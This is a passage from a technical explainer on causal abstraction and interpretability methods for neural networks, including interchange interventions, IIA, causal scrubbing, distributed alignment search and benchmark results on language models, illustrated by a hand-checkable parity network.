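In an example election with 99 voters and two advertisements, the high-level model replaces the individual votes with the totals of three groups of 33. Running an advertisement is the same intervention at both levels. Making voter 3 vote yes has no high-level counterpart, because it does not determine the total of voter 3's group.

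Geiger and colleagues adapted constructive abstraction to networks. Their definition starts from an alignment, which assigns each high-level variable its own set of units, with no unit in two sets, and puts any remaining units aside. The alignment also gives each high-level variable a map from the values of its units to the values of the variable. We translate a state by applying all the maps, and we translate an intervention that fixes every unit in one or more sets by applying the maps for those sets. An intervention that fixes only part of a set has no translation, as with voter 3. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network, under that alignment, if the equation above holds for every intervention that has a translation.

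Lorenz and Tull (2026) write in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that the field has no unified formalism and no consensus about which of several related notions of abstraction suits which situation. They show that exact transformation, constructive abstraction and the swapping tests described below are all cases of one mathematical scheme. They also propose a stricter notion, under which each rule of the high-level model must match the part of the network that carries it out, whereas constructive abstraction compares only the results of interventions. It is still not known how often ordinary examples meet the stricter standard.

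### A network that compares bits in pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network for the four-bit parity function (the version that returns 1 when the number of ones is even) which is small enough to check by hand. The first hidden layer compares neighbouring bits:

P1 = max(0, X1 − X2)

P2 = max(0, X2 − X1)

P3 = max(0, X3 − X4)

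P4 = max(0, X4 − X3)

The second hidden layer combines the comparisons:

Q1 = max(0, P1 + P2 − P3 − P4)

Q2 = max(0, P3 + P4 − P1 − P2)

Q3 = P1 + P2

Q4 = P3 + P4

The output is max(0, Q1 + Q2 − 0.99·Q3 − 0.99·Q4). The network's answer is 1 if this is zero and 0 if it is positive.

(The paper prints the last two weights as +0.99, which must be a slip. With that sign, the input 1, 0, 1, 0 gives an output of 1.98 and hence the answer 0, although it has two ones. The formula for the larger network that this one simplifies subtracts both terms.)

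P1 + P2 is 1 when X1 and X2 differ and 0 when they are equal, so it always equals the variable A of the adjacent-pairs model. Likewise, P3 + P4 always equals B. If A and B are both 0, every hidden unit is 0 and so is the output. If just one of them is 1, then Q1 + Q2 is 1, and subtracting 0.99 leaves 0.01. If both are 1, then Q1 and Q2 are 0, the sum is −1.98, and the output is 0. So the network's answer is 1 exactly when A equals B.

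The alignment assigns P1 and P2 to A and P3 and P4 to B, matches the inputs and the answer to their counterparts in the network, and leaves Q1 to Q4 unassigned. The map for A returns 0 if P1 and P2 are equal and 1 if they differ. Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment breaks down into three operations. Here, we first ignore the second hidden layer, then merge P1 and P2 into one variable whose value is a pair of numbers, then treat the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same value. The last step discards which of the two bits was 1, information the rest of the network never uses.

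The map for A must have no value at (1, 1). Real inputs produce the pairs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) for P1 and P2, but never (1, 1). If an experimenter sets P1 and P2 both to 1 while P3 and P4 are 0, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the answer is 0. If the map assigned A = 0 to this pair because the two units are equal, the high-level model would predict 1 with B = 0, and the equation would fail. Beckers and Halpern did not allow such gaps in the map, but Geiger and colleagues do. The abstraction then covers only those internal values that some input produces, so a successful abstraction does not show what will happen if someone steers the network by pushing its activations beyond that range.

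### Interchange interventions

Writing out maps like these for a large network would be laborious, so the usual test is an interchange intervention, which avoids it. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, while fixing some of its units to the values they take on a second input, the source. The experimenter does the same to the high-level model, fixing the corresponding variable to its value on the source. Because both values come from the source, they match automatically, and each unit receives only a value it can take on a real input.

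For the base input 0, 0, 0, 1, P1 to P4 are 0, 0, 0 and 1. For the source input 1, 0, 1, 1, they are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Each input has an odd number of ones, so the network's answer to both is 0. When the base is run again with P1 and P2 taken from the source, the first hidden layer becomes 1, 0, 0, 1, the output falls from 0.01 to 0, and the answer changes to 1.

The adjacent-pairs model predicts this change. It takes A = 1 from the source and B = 1 from the base, and returns 1 because they are equal. If P1 and P2 carry the crossed-pairs model's variable C, that model takes C = 0 from the source (where X1 and X3 are both 1) and D = 1 from the base (where X2 is 0 and X4 is 1), and predicts 0. The swap therefore distinguishes the two models, which ordinary testing could not do.

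The full procedure is as follows.

1. Choose a high-level model and one of its intermediate variables.
2. Choose the units that are supposed to carry the variable.
3. Choose pairs of base and source inputs.
4. For each pair, fix the variable in the high-level model to its source value, run the model on the base, and record the answer as the prediction.
5. Make the same swap in the network and record its answer.
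6. Count how often the two answers agree.

The resulting score is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (1/n) · Σ 1[N(b, s) = H(b, s)]

The sum runs over the n pairs of a base b and a source s. N(b, s) and H(b, s) are the answers of the network and the high-level model after the swap, and the bracket is 1 when they are equal and 0 otherwise.

If the base and the source are the same input, the swap replaces each value with itself, so neither the high-level model's output nor the network's changes. If the high-level model solves the task, IIA on these pairs is therefore the network's accuracy.

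The 16 inputs form 256 pairs, few enough to count exactly. The base bits are b1 to b4 and the source bits are s1 to s4. After the swap of P1 and P2, the network compares the first pair of source bits with the second pair of base bits, so it outputs 1 when s1 + s2 + b3 + b4 is even. The adjacent-pairs model predicts the same output. The crossed-pairs model predicts 1 when s1 + s3 + b2 + b4 is even. Since s1 and b4 appear in both sums, this prediction is right exactly when s2 + s3 + b2 + b3 is even. Of the 16 ways to fill in those four bits, 8 have an even sum, and each occurs in 16 pairs, so the prediction is right in 128 pairs. The counting model predicts the network's output on the source, which by the same reasoning is right exactly when s3 + s4 + b3 + b4 is even, again in 128 pairs.

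| Variable supposed to be in P1 and P2 | Correct when base = source (16 pairs) | Correct on the other 240 pairs | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (adjacent pairs) | 16 | 240 | 100% |
| C (crossed pairs) | 16 | 112 | 50% |
| N (counting) | 16 | 112 | 50% |

For a task with two equally common answers, guessing would score 50%. The hypothesis that P1 and P2 do nothing would also score 50%, because half of the swaps leave A unchanged. So an IIA of, say, 70% means little until we know what a wrong hypothesis would score on the same pairs. Tasks with many possible answers are more informative. In Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two before it adds the third. The base 1, 3, 5 normally gives 9. If we replace its first partial sum with the one from the source 4, 5, 6, which is 4 + 5 = 9, the predicted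 output is 9 + 5 = 14, which a network with a different structure would rarely produce by chance.

A low score is evidence against the combination of a model and a choice of units, not against the model alone. The correct model also scores 50% if we look for A in P3 and P4 instead. In the parity network, we can rule out the crossed-pairs model for every choice of hidden units. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both set every hidden unit to 0, but C is 0 on one and 1 on the other, so no set of hidden units can encode C. Such an argument is usually unavailable for a large trained network, where a failed test may just mean that the experimenter tested the wrong units.

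Testing one variable at a time is also weaker than the definition, which covers interventions on several variables at once. In the parity network, we can take A from one source and B from another, giving 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations of a base and two sources. The adjacent-pairs model predicts the answer correctly for all of them, because the answer depends only on A and B for any values that real inputs produce. Geiger and colleagues work through a larger version with three shapes in place of the two bit values. It has 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs of base and source, and 531,441 combinations with two sources, and they supply code that checks them all.

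### What can a perfect score miss?

IIA compares only the final answers, while the definition requires every high-level variable to have the right value. This difference matters even in the parity network. Suppose the hypothesis is that the whole first hidden layer, P1 to P4, carries N, the number of ones. Swapping the whole layer makes the network give the source's answer, and fixing N to its source value makes the counting model do the same. The two agree on all 256 pairs, so IIA is 100%.

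But the claim is false, because the layer takes the same values on the input 0, 0, 0, 0, where N is 0, as on 1, 1, 0, 0, where N is 2. No function can map those units' values to N, so the counting model is not a constructive abstraction under this alignment. The swaps show only that the layer as a whole determines the answer, and any other variable that determines the answer would also have passed. Tests are more informative when the chosen units are a small part of a layer and the rest of the computation has to combine their values with other values.

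Constructive abstraction is also all or nothing, and trained networks rarely satisfy it on every input. Geiger and colleagues therefore define an approximate version that requires three choices: a measure of how similar two high-level states are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that turns the similarities into one number. IIA sets similarity to 1 if the answers match and 0 if they do not, then averages over whatever distribution of interventions the experimenter chooses.

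The largest discrepancy is a reasonable alternative to the average. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines a graded notion of abstraction this way, taking the maximum over all interventions. The choice matters when failures are rare but systematic. For example, a network can have an IIA of 99% and still depart from the high-level model every time some unusual word appears in the source. Such failures may not matter for predicting typical behaviour, but a safety guarantee has to cover the worst case.

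### An early test on language

After a smaller study in 2020, researchers at Stanford ran the first large test of this kind in 2021. The task was natural language inference, in which a model classifies a pair of sentences by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences came from templates and contained many quantifiers, negations and modifiers. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The high-level model was the rule-based program that had produced the labels. It compared aligned words, then aligned phrases, then whole sentences.

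The researchers used the hardest version of the task, with the smallest training set from which a simple symbolic program could work out the remaining examples. After further training on the task, BERT scored 88.5% on new examples. An LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 46.3% when trained from random weights. BERT's score suggested that it might have learned something like the program's phrase-by-phrase structure.

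Each hypothesis concerned one variable, such as the relation between the object phrases "stale bread" and "bread", and a swap changed only that variable. For example, if the base compares "some happy baker" with "no baker", the label is "contradiction", because a happy baker is a baker. If the source supplies the opposite relation, in which the first phrase is broader, the program predicts "neutral", as it would for "some baker" and "no happy baker". The researchers tested dozens of locations in BERT's twelve layers for each variable.

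They took 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly and ran swaps on all one million ordered pairs. Rather than report an average, they looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted label. At least one swap in the group had to change the label, to exclude variables that the network never used. Within such a group, the high-level model is an abstraction of the network without exception.

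| Relation between the two sentences' | Largest group in BERT (% of examples) | Largest group in the LSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| object noun phrases | 38.3 | 0.7 |
| negations | 21.4 | 0.7 |
| object adjectives | 14.1 | 0.9 |
| subject quantifiers | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| subject nouns | 5.5 | 1.2 |

The best result came from a single vector in BERT's fourth layer, above the adjective in the first sentence's object. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) therefore describes BERT as having only partially learned to represent the relations between phrases. Probes could read the relation between the object phrases from nearly every location the researchers examined, but swaps had the predicted effect in only a few. The deletion experiments on BERT showed the same gap between the information that can be read from a network and the information it uses.

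The 38.3% figure is optimistic because the researchers picked the group after seeing the results and picked the location from dozens. It does not guarantee a similar result on new examples. Rival versions of the hypothesis, which added one word to the object phrases or removed one or two, produced groups of 8.8% to 37.2%, so the best was only about a percentage point behind. The LSTM is the better control, since the same search through its activations never found a group larger than 2.5%. Searching alone therefore does not explain BERT's result.

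### Activation patching and causal scrubbing

Geiger, Harding and Icard note that interchange interventions on networks are also called "activation patching" and "resampling ablation". People who use the term activation patching usually run the network on a clean prompt, where it behaves as it should, and a corrupted prompt, where it does not. They then copy part of the clean run into the corrupted run and measure how much of the clean behaviour returns, without a high-level model that predicts an answer for each swap.

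Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the usual score as

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is some measure of the behaviour, and values below 0 or above 1 are cut off at those limits. In a standard test, the prompt tells of Mary and John going to a store where John gives a drink to someone, and the measure is how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word. A recovery of 1 means that the patched part was enough to restore the preference in full.

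Recovery shows that a part affects the answer, but it may not show what information the part carries. Among the 256 pairs of parity inputs, 128 have different answers for base and source. Copying P1 and P2 from the source restores the source's answer in 64 of these and does nothing in the other 64, so the average recovery is 50%. A network that compares X1 with X3 and X2 with X4 would also give 50%, so the average cannot distinguish the two structures. The earlier swap that did distinguish them would be left out of the data, because both of its inputs have the answer 0 and the denominator would be zero. That swap was informative because the mixture gave an answer that neither input gives on its own, which only someone with a high-level model would think to predict.

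Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, starts with an explicit hypothesis and makes only the swaps that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true. If P1 and P2 carry only A, then replacing their values on an input that begins 1, 0 with their values on an input that begins 0, 1 should not change the answer. The method replaces all parts of the network in this way at once, each from its own source. When one part feeds two later parts, each of them receives a separate copy with a separate source. This mixes more inputs than an ordinary interchange intervention can, but the number of copies may grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

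The two methods usually agree, but each accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects. Causal scrubbing does not detect when a hypothesis attributes too much information to part of a network. Suppose the hypothesis is that P1 and P2 hold a copy of all four bits, that P3 and P4 hold another, and that the output compares X1 with X3 using the first copy and X2 with X4 using the second. This restates the crossed-pairs model and is wrong. Causal scrubbing accepts it because the only input that matches the base on all four bits is the base itself, so there is nothing to swap and the output stays the same. Interchange interventions do change the supposed copies, and the hypothesis gets an IIA of 50%.

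Interchange interventions can miss a false hypothesis about a redundant network if the experimenter swaps only one unit at a time. For example, a network might have five identical units, each of which checks whether a number lies between 10 and 20, and output the majority answer. A false hypothesis says that two units check for "at least 10", two for "at most 20" and one for both, and that the network outputs yes if at least four units output yes. Swapping any single unit leaves the network's answer unchanged because the other four still form a majority, and the false hypothesis always predicts the same result. Swapping two units together exposes the error. If the base input is 15 and the experimenter replaces the values of the two supposed "at least 10" units with those from a run on 3, three units still output yes. The hypothesis therefore predicts no, but the network outputs yes because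 three of five is a majority. Causal scrubbing replaces everything at once, so it rejects the hypothesis without the experimenter having to choose which units to swap together.

Both methods accept the false claim that the first layer of the parity network carries the number of ones, because both check only the output. Causal scrubbing can also miss errors if its user compares average answers. When we scrub the parity network according to the crossed-pairs model, its answers become random. Half of the answers are 1 both before and after scrubbing, so the average answer stays the same, but the average error rises from 0 to 50%. The user should therefore compare errors, or compare the answers one by one as IIA does.

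### How many swaps does a claim need?

The parity network has few enough pairs to test them all, but a language model has far too many, so its reported IIA is an estimate from a sample. Asiaee observes that papers commonly run a few thousand swaps and report a single number without a margin of error, and explains how to add one.

The simplest case is an experimenter who decides on the number of swaps beforehand and draws each pair independently. A classical inequality due to Hoeffding guarantees that the measured score is within ε of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of swaps is at least

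n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A sample of 738 swaps is enough for a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, and 18,445 swaps are enough for a margin of 1 point, regardless of the network's size. Fewer swaps are needed when all of them succeed. If 300 independent swaps all succeed, an exact calculation puts the true failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence.

These figures assume that the swaps are independent, which is often not true in experiments. The million pairs in the 2021 test of BERT came from only 1,000 examples, each used in about 2,000 pairs, so they provided much weaker evidence than a million independent swaps would have. An experimenter who tries 50 locations and reports the best also needs more swaps. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the 50 locations, so each location needs 1,521 swaps instead of 738 for the same 5-point margin.

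Experimenters also tend to watch the score as it comes in and stop when it looks convincing, which invalidates an ordinary margin of error. Asiaee instead uses a confidence sequence, a margin that holds at every point in the experiment simultaneously. In its basic form, this margin is wider. After 5,000 swaps it is 4.6 points, compared with 1.9 if the experimenter had fixed the number of swaps in advance.

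A version based on betting needs far fewer swaps. For each possible true score m, imagine a gambler who starts with one coin and bets on every swap that the score is not m. If the score really is m, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 coins. The experimenter can therefore discard m once the gambler reaches 20 coins, and the values not yet discarded form the confidence interval. The interval narrows faster when the results hardly vary, because the gambler then wins quickly against wrong values.

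Asiaee tried both methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits, using smaller networks as the high-level model. One smaller network kept only the 256 of 512 units in a hidden layer whose activations varied the most. The basic method needed 1,141 swaps to certify that this network agreed with the original on at least 90% of swaps, while the betting method needed 64. On GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, the betting method took 357 runs to certify that a group of 13 attention heads (components that move information between words) recovered at least 95% of the preference for "Mary" on average. The basic method could not certify this within its limit of 2,000 runs.

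Margins also show when a ranking is premature. On the digits, the estimated gap between two ways of shrinking the network was 3.3 points. The basic method gave a margin of 6.7 points on that gap, so there might have been no difference. The betting method narrowed the margin to 1.6 points, which was enough to rank them.

Experimenters who find a failure naturally look for similar ones. This is good practice, but the average over swaps chosen this way no longer estimates the original score. To correct for this, Asiaee keeps drawing a fixed share of the swaps in the original way and gives less weight to swaps that the search has made more frequent. The weighted average then estimates the original score, but searching for failures does not always reduce the number of swaps needed. For the 256-unit network, certification took 131 swaps with the search and 64 without it.

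The choice of swaps can matter far more than their number. In the digit experiment, each swap exchanged a random selection of units between two images. When each unit had a 10% chance of being exchanged, the 256-unit network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%, and none of the twelve smaller networks in the comparison could be certified at 90%. The first figure measures agreement under mild disturbances and the second under severe ones, so neither is the single correct figure. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without its distribution of swaps, and Asiaee recommends reporting results for several distributions.

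Asiaee states that certifying a score does not certify the explanation behind it. More swaps make the estimate of IIA more precise, but they cannot reveal an error that IIA does not measure. For example, the claim that the parity network's first layer carries the number of ones is false, even though its IIA is 100% over every possible pair, which leaves no sampling error.

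## How are causal variables found when they are spread over many units?

To run an interchange intervention, an experimenter must choose which units to swap. The parity network was designed to store A in P1 and P2, so the choice was easy, but in a trained network the experimenter doesn't know in advance which units carry a variable. A layer of 4,096 units has 2^4096 subsets, too many to search. Even an exhaustive search could fail, because a variable may be spread over units that also carry other variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the layer's activation vector after which the variable has its own coordinates.

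### Why units and concepts come apart

Ordinary training does nothing to ensure that each concept gets its own unit. If a layer passes on its activation vector without a rectifier, we could rotate the vector by any angle and build the reverse rotation into the next layer's weights. The network would compute the same function, but every unit would hold a different mixture of quantities.

Much of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, works this way. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. Every layer reads this vector, called the residual stream, and adds to it. Its individual units have no special status. Units with a rectifier or similar function are more likely to match something a person can name, because that function acts on each unit separately.

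The residual stream also has limited space. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, expect it to carry more variables at once than it has dimensions. This is possible because a space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Even if Cammarata is right that most units in a language model have one main function, many units may still contribute to the same concept.

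The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, which has one axis for each unit. A concept's value is how far the activation vector extends along the concept's direction. If this is right, a concept that can't be read from any single unit can still be easy to recover, because its value is a weighted sum of the units' activations.

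In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) describe a growing consensus around this idea, but also growing evidence of more complicated shapes. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Shafran and colleagues modelled the activations of two language models as thousands of regions, each with a few directions of variation, and found that a broad concept such as emotion typically covered several neighbouring regions.

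DAS needs only a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which each variable occupies a linear subspace, the set of all linear combinations of a few directions. The circle of weekdays fits into a two-dimensional subspace. A concept scattered over separate regions might not fit into any low-dimensional subspace.

### A variable that no unit shows

We can hide A in the parity network by adding a layer of two units, without rectifiers, after the comparisons. With A for P1 + P2 and B for P3 + P4, the new units are

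U1 = (A + B)/√2

U2 = (B − A)/√2

The next layer undoes the mixing, so the network's answers do not change. In terms of the new units, the answer is 1 when the absolute value of U2 is at most 0.99·U1.

| A | B | U1 | U2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |

Neither unit's value determines A. U1 is 0.71 whether A is 1 and B is 0 or the other way round, and U2 is 0 whether both are 0 or both are 1. Over all 256 pairs of inputs, the output after swapping U1, U2 or both matches the adjacent-pairs model's prediction exactly half the time, no better than under a useless hypothesis. An experimenter who tested every set of units in this layer would wrongly conclude that the layer does not carry A.

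Rotating the pair of units by 45° gives two new coordinates:

V1 = (U1 − U2)/√2 = A

V2 = (U1 + U2)/√2 = B

In one example, the base has A = 0 and B = 0, and the source has A = 1 and B = 0. The adjacent-pairs model predicts that the answer will change from 1 to 0. Swapping U1 alone gives (0.71, 0), and the answer stays at 1. Swapping V1 and rotating back gives (0.71, −0.71), and the answer changes to 0 as predicted. Swapping V1 gives the predicted answer for all 256 pairs of base and source.

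*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DAS with a milder case. A network computes whether two inputs are both true, and its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20°. The first unit exceeds 0.5 exactly when the first input is true, so a probe could read that input from it. But when the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true), replacing the first unit's base value with its source value leaves the output false when it should become true. This happens because the second unit also carries part of the first input, and that part still comes from the base. Undoing the rotation before the swap gives the right answer.

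### Distributed alignment search

In these examples we knew the rotation. DAS learns it, as follows.

1. Choose a high-level model, one of its variables, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions k. In a language model, choose a token position too.
2. Freeze the network's weights.
3. Start from a random orthogonal matrix R, which represents a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.
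4. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply the layer's activation vector from each run by R.
5. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
6. Run the rest of the network from the altered vector.
7. Adjust R to make the high-level model's prediction for the same swap more probable.
8. Repeat over many pairs, then measure the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new ones.

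If h_b and h_s are the activation vectors on the base and the source, the altered vector is

h_new = Rᵀ · [ (I − D) · R · h_b + D · R · h_s ]

D is a matrix with ones in the first k places on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it keeps the first k coordinates and I − D keeps the others. Rᵀ is the transpose of R, which is also its inverse because R is orthogonal. If R is the identity matrix, the formula describes an ordinary swap of the first k units.

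The loss that gradient descent minimises is the cross-entropy

L(R) = −(1/n) · Σ log p_R(H(b, s))

The sum runs over n pairs. H(b, s) is the answer the high-level model predicts, and p_R is the probability the network gives to this answer after the swap. A pair adds about 0.1 to the sum if this probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. IIA could not serve as the loss because it counts each swap as either right or wrong, so it has no slope for gradient descent to follow.

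An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and angles, so training R can change which directions the swap affects but cannot add computation the way a more flexible map might.

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a task similar to the parity task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. In the first of the trained network's three hidden layers, DAS found subspaces for both equality relations with an IIA of 100%. A brute-force search through groups of neighbouring units reached 60%, and the set of units closest to the learned subspaces reached 73%. These are the best results from three attempts, scored on the same examples used to train the rotation.

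They also checked whether the subspace for "the first two objects are equal" merely stored the objects. They used a second rotation inside that subspace to look for the identity of the first object, and it scored 51%, about chance. The result was different in BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence entails another when a single word differs. DAS found a subspace for the relation between the two words, such as "taxi" entailing "car", with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation split that subspace into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. So despite the perfect score, the subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

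### Learning the size and the place

DAS leaves the experimenter to guess the layer, the token position and k. *Boundless DAS*, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Interpretability at Scale*, learns k as well. It gives the i-th rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, which sets how much of that coordinate comes from the source:

m_i = σ((i − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − i)/β)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and b₁ and b₂ are the learned edges of a window of coordinates. Lowering β during training makes the edges sharper, until each coordinate is either inside the window or outside it. For a representation with 1,024 dimensions, learning the edges replaces up to 1,024 separate runs of DAS with one. But training must fit the whole rotation matrix, which has 16.8 million entries for a model with 4,096 units per layer. Training can also settle on a poor solution,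 so Wu and colleagues ran each search three times and kept the best result. They still needed a separate search for every layer and position.

HyperDAS, a 2025 variant, automates the choice of token position. According to Muratore and Mathis, it uses a hypernetwork (a network that produces settings for another) to do this. The experimenter must therefore train a second network.

*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) instead uses a quick measurement to decide where to look. It swaps the activations at each candidate location between pairs of inputs and records how the output probabilities change. It records the same kind of change for each variable of the high-level model. It then matches the two sets of records by optimal transport, a technique that pairs two distributions so that the total difference between paired items is as small as possible. This gives a weight to each combination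 of variable and location. The experimenter can swap activations at the best-matching locations directly, or run DAS only in the layer they indicate.

| Task and network | PLOT alone | PLOT, then DAS | DAS everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of pairs, small network | 99.3%, 4 seconds | not reported | 99.7%, 184 seconds |
| Four-bit addition, small recurrent network | 93.6%, 20 seconds | 99.1%, 15 seconds | 99.1%, 55 seconds |
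| Multiple choice, Gemma-2-2B | 86.1%, 68 minutes | 87.5%, 25 minutes | 89.6%, 510 minutes |

The percentages are average IIA on new pairs. Using PLOT to guide DAS saves a lot of time with little or no loss of accuracy, and the two-point gap on multiple choice is no larger than the variation between runs. PLOT alone is less impressive on multiple choice, where a simpler method that learns which principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) to swap reached 85.7% in 15 minutes.

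On the equality task, PLOT used single units with no rotation. It may have succeeded where earlier unit-based searches failed because it can combine units from different layers and multiplies the swapped difference by a fitted strength. It can therefore set units to values that no real input produces, whereas an ordinary interchange intervention on one layer's units does not.

### Price brackets in Alpaca

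In 2023, Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA with extra training to follow instructions. They believed theirs was the first study of this kind on a large general-purpose language model. Each prompt asked Alpaca to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

They tested four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly. Two check the amount against the price limits, one represents the midpoint of the bracket, and one represents the whole bracket as a single variable. They searched seven of the 32 layers, at every token from the start of the amount to the end of the prompt.

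| Variable in the high-level model | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint of the bracket | 70% | about 60% |
| The bracket itself | 72% | about 60% |

The first two hypotheses beat the random baseline by about 40 points and the others by about 10. An IIA can exceed the model's accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects an error. The best results for the limit checks appeared around layer 10 at the position just after the amount, and then at the last token in later layers. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca makes the comparison early and copies the result to where it is used. Successful searches used only 5 to 10% of the dimensions.

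The more convincing evidence is that the subspaces kept working when the prompts changed. A rotation trained on the bracket from $5.49 to $8.49 had an IIA of 94% on that bracket and 95% on the bracket from $2.51 to $5.51. Adding irrelevant text before the prompt, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", lowered the best IIA by only about 3 points. Wu and colleagues also ran Boundless DAS on a LLaMA with random weights, which cannot do the task. Its IIA reached at most 69%, slightly above the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and fell to 0% in all the transfer tests. Because the search is flexible enough to partly fit a random network, a good score on one set of prompts is weak evidence without a transfer test.

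### A shared benchmark

Results like these are hard to compare because each study picks its own task and measures. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes the tasks, the pairs of inputs and the scoring. It uses four language models: GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Its tests for locating variables include multiple-choice questions, two-digit addition, facts about cities, and working out who receives an object (for example, that John gave the drink to Mary). The tests exclude inputs that the model gets wrong.

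The multiple-choice test shows how well-chosen pairs can separate two variables, the position of the right answer and its label. In an example from Muratore and Mathis, the base question offers four colours labelled X, C, P and A, and the second is right, so the normal answer is C. The source question has the labels K, B, Q and D, and its fourth option is right. The swap should produce A, the base's fourth label, if the chosen coordinates carry the position, and D if they carry the label.

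Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with masking, which learns which existing features to swap. The features were single units, principal components, or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. As a baseline, they swapped the whole vector. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) later reported results for two extensions of DAS that add a nonlinear step during training. The table gives the IIA for Llama-3.1 averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

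| Method | Position of answer | Answer label | City's continent | City's country | City's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Masking, single units | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Masking, principal components | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| Masking, autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
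| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |
| DAS with nonlinear network | 81 (94) | 95 (100) | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) |
| DAS with simple nonlinear function | not reported | not reported | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |

DAS scores higher on average than every form of masking, which supports analyzing directions rather than single units. Autoencoder features score lower than single units in every column, and their averages are 3 to 8 points lower.

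The position column is a better test than the answer-label column. In the best layer, even swapping the whole vector transfers the answer label every time, because by then the vector contains the answer. For the position, swapping the whole vector reaches only 68%.

The scores for cities have a different baseline, because a swap that did nothing would score about 50%. The swap should change the answer on the half of the prompts that ask about the attribute under test, and leave it the same on the other half, which ask about something else. An average of 58% for countries is therefore only a modest success. The nonlinear extensions improve on this considerably, but Arad and colleagues warn that they need more controls, because the map may learn the variable itself rather than find it in the model. No method did well on the carried one in two-digit addition.

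Two later methods come close to DAS with less supervision. Shafran and colleagues find regions without using a high-level model. They report that these regions beat masking single units on five of eight tasks and were often competitive with DAS. In November 2026, Muratore and Mathis matched DAS with the same amount of data and training, using a shorter description of the variable.

### How Llama adds months

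Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They also tested weekdays, hours and plain sums. For offsets of up to one full cycle, the model was right 82% of the time on months, 92% on weekdays and 97% on hours. The experiments indicate that it adds 6 and 8 (August's number) as ordinary numbers, gets 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps round the circle in which it arranges the months.

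The researchers first used DAS with a high-level model that has three variables: the starting month, the offset and the resulting month. They needed at most 16 dimensions for any variable. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, which processes each token separately, they could swap the starting month or the offset at the last token with an IIA above 95%. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while the resulting month became available. Weekdays, hours and plain sums showed a similar pattern at the same layer.

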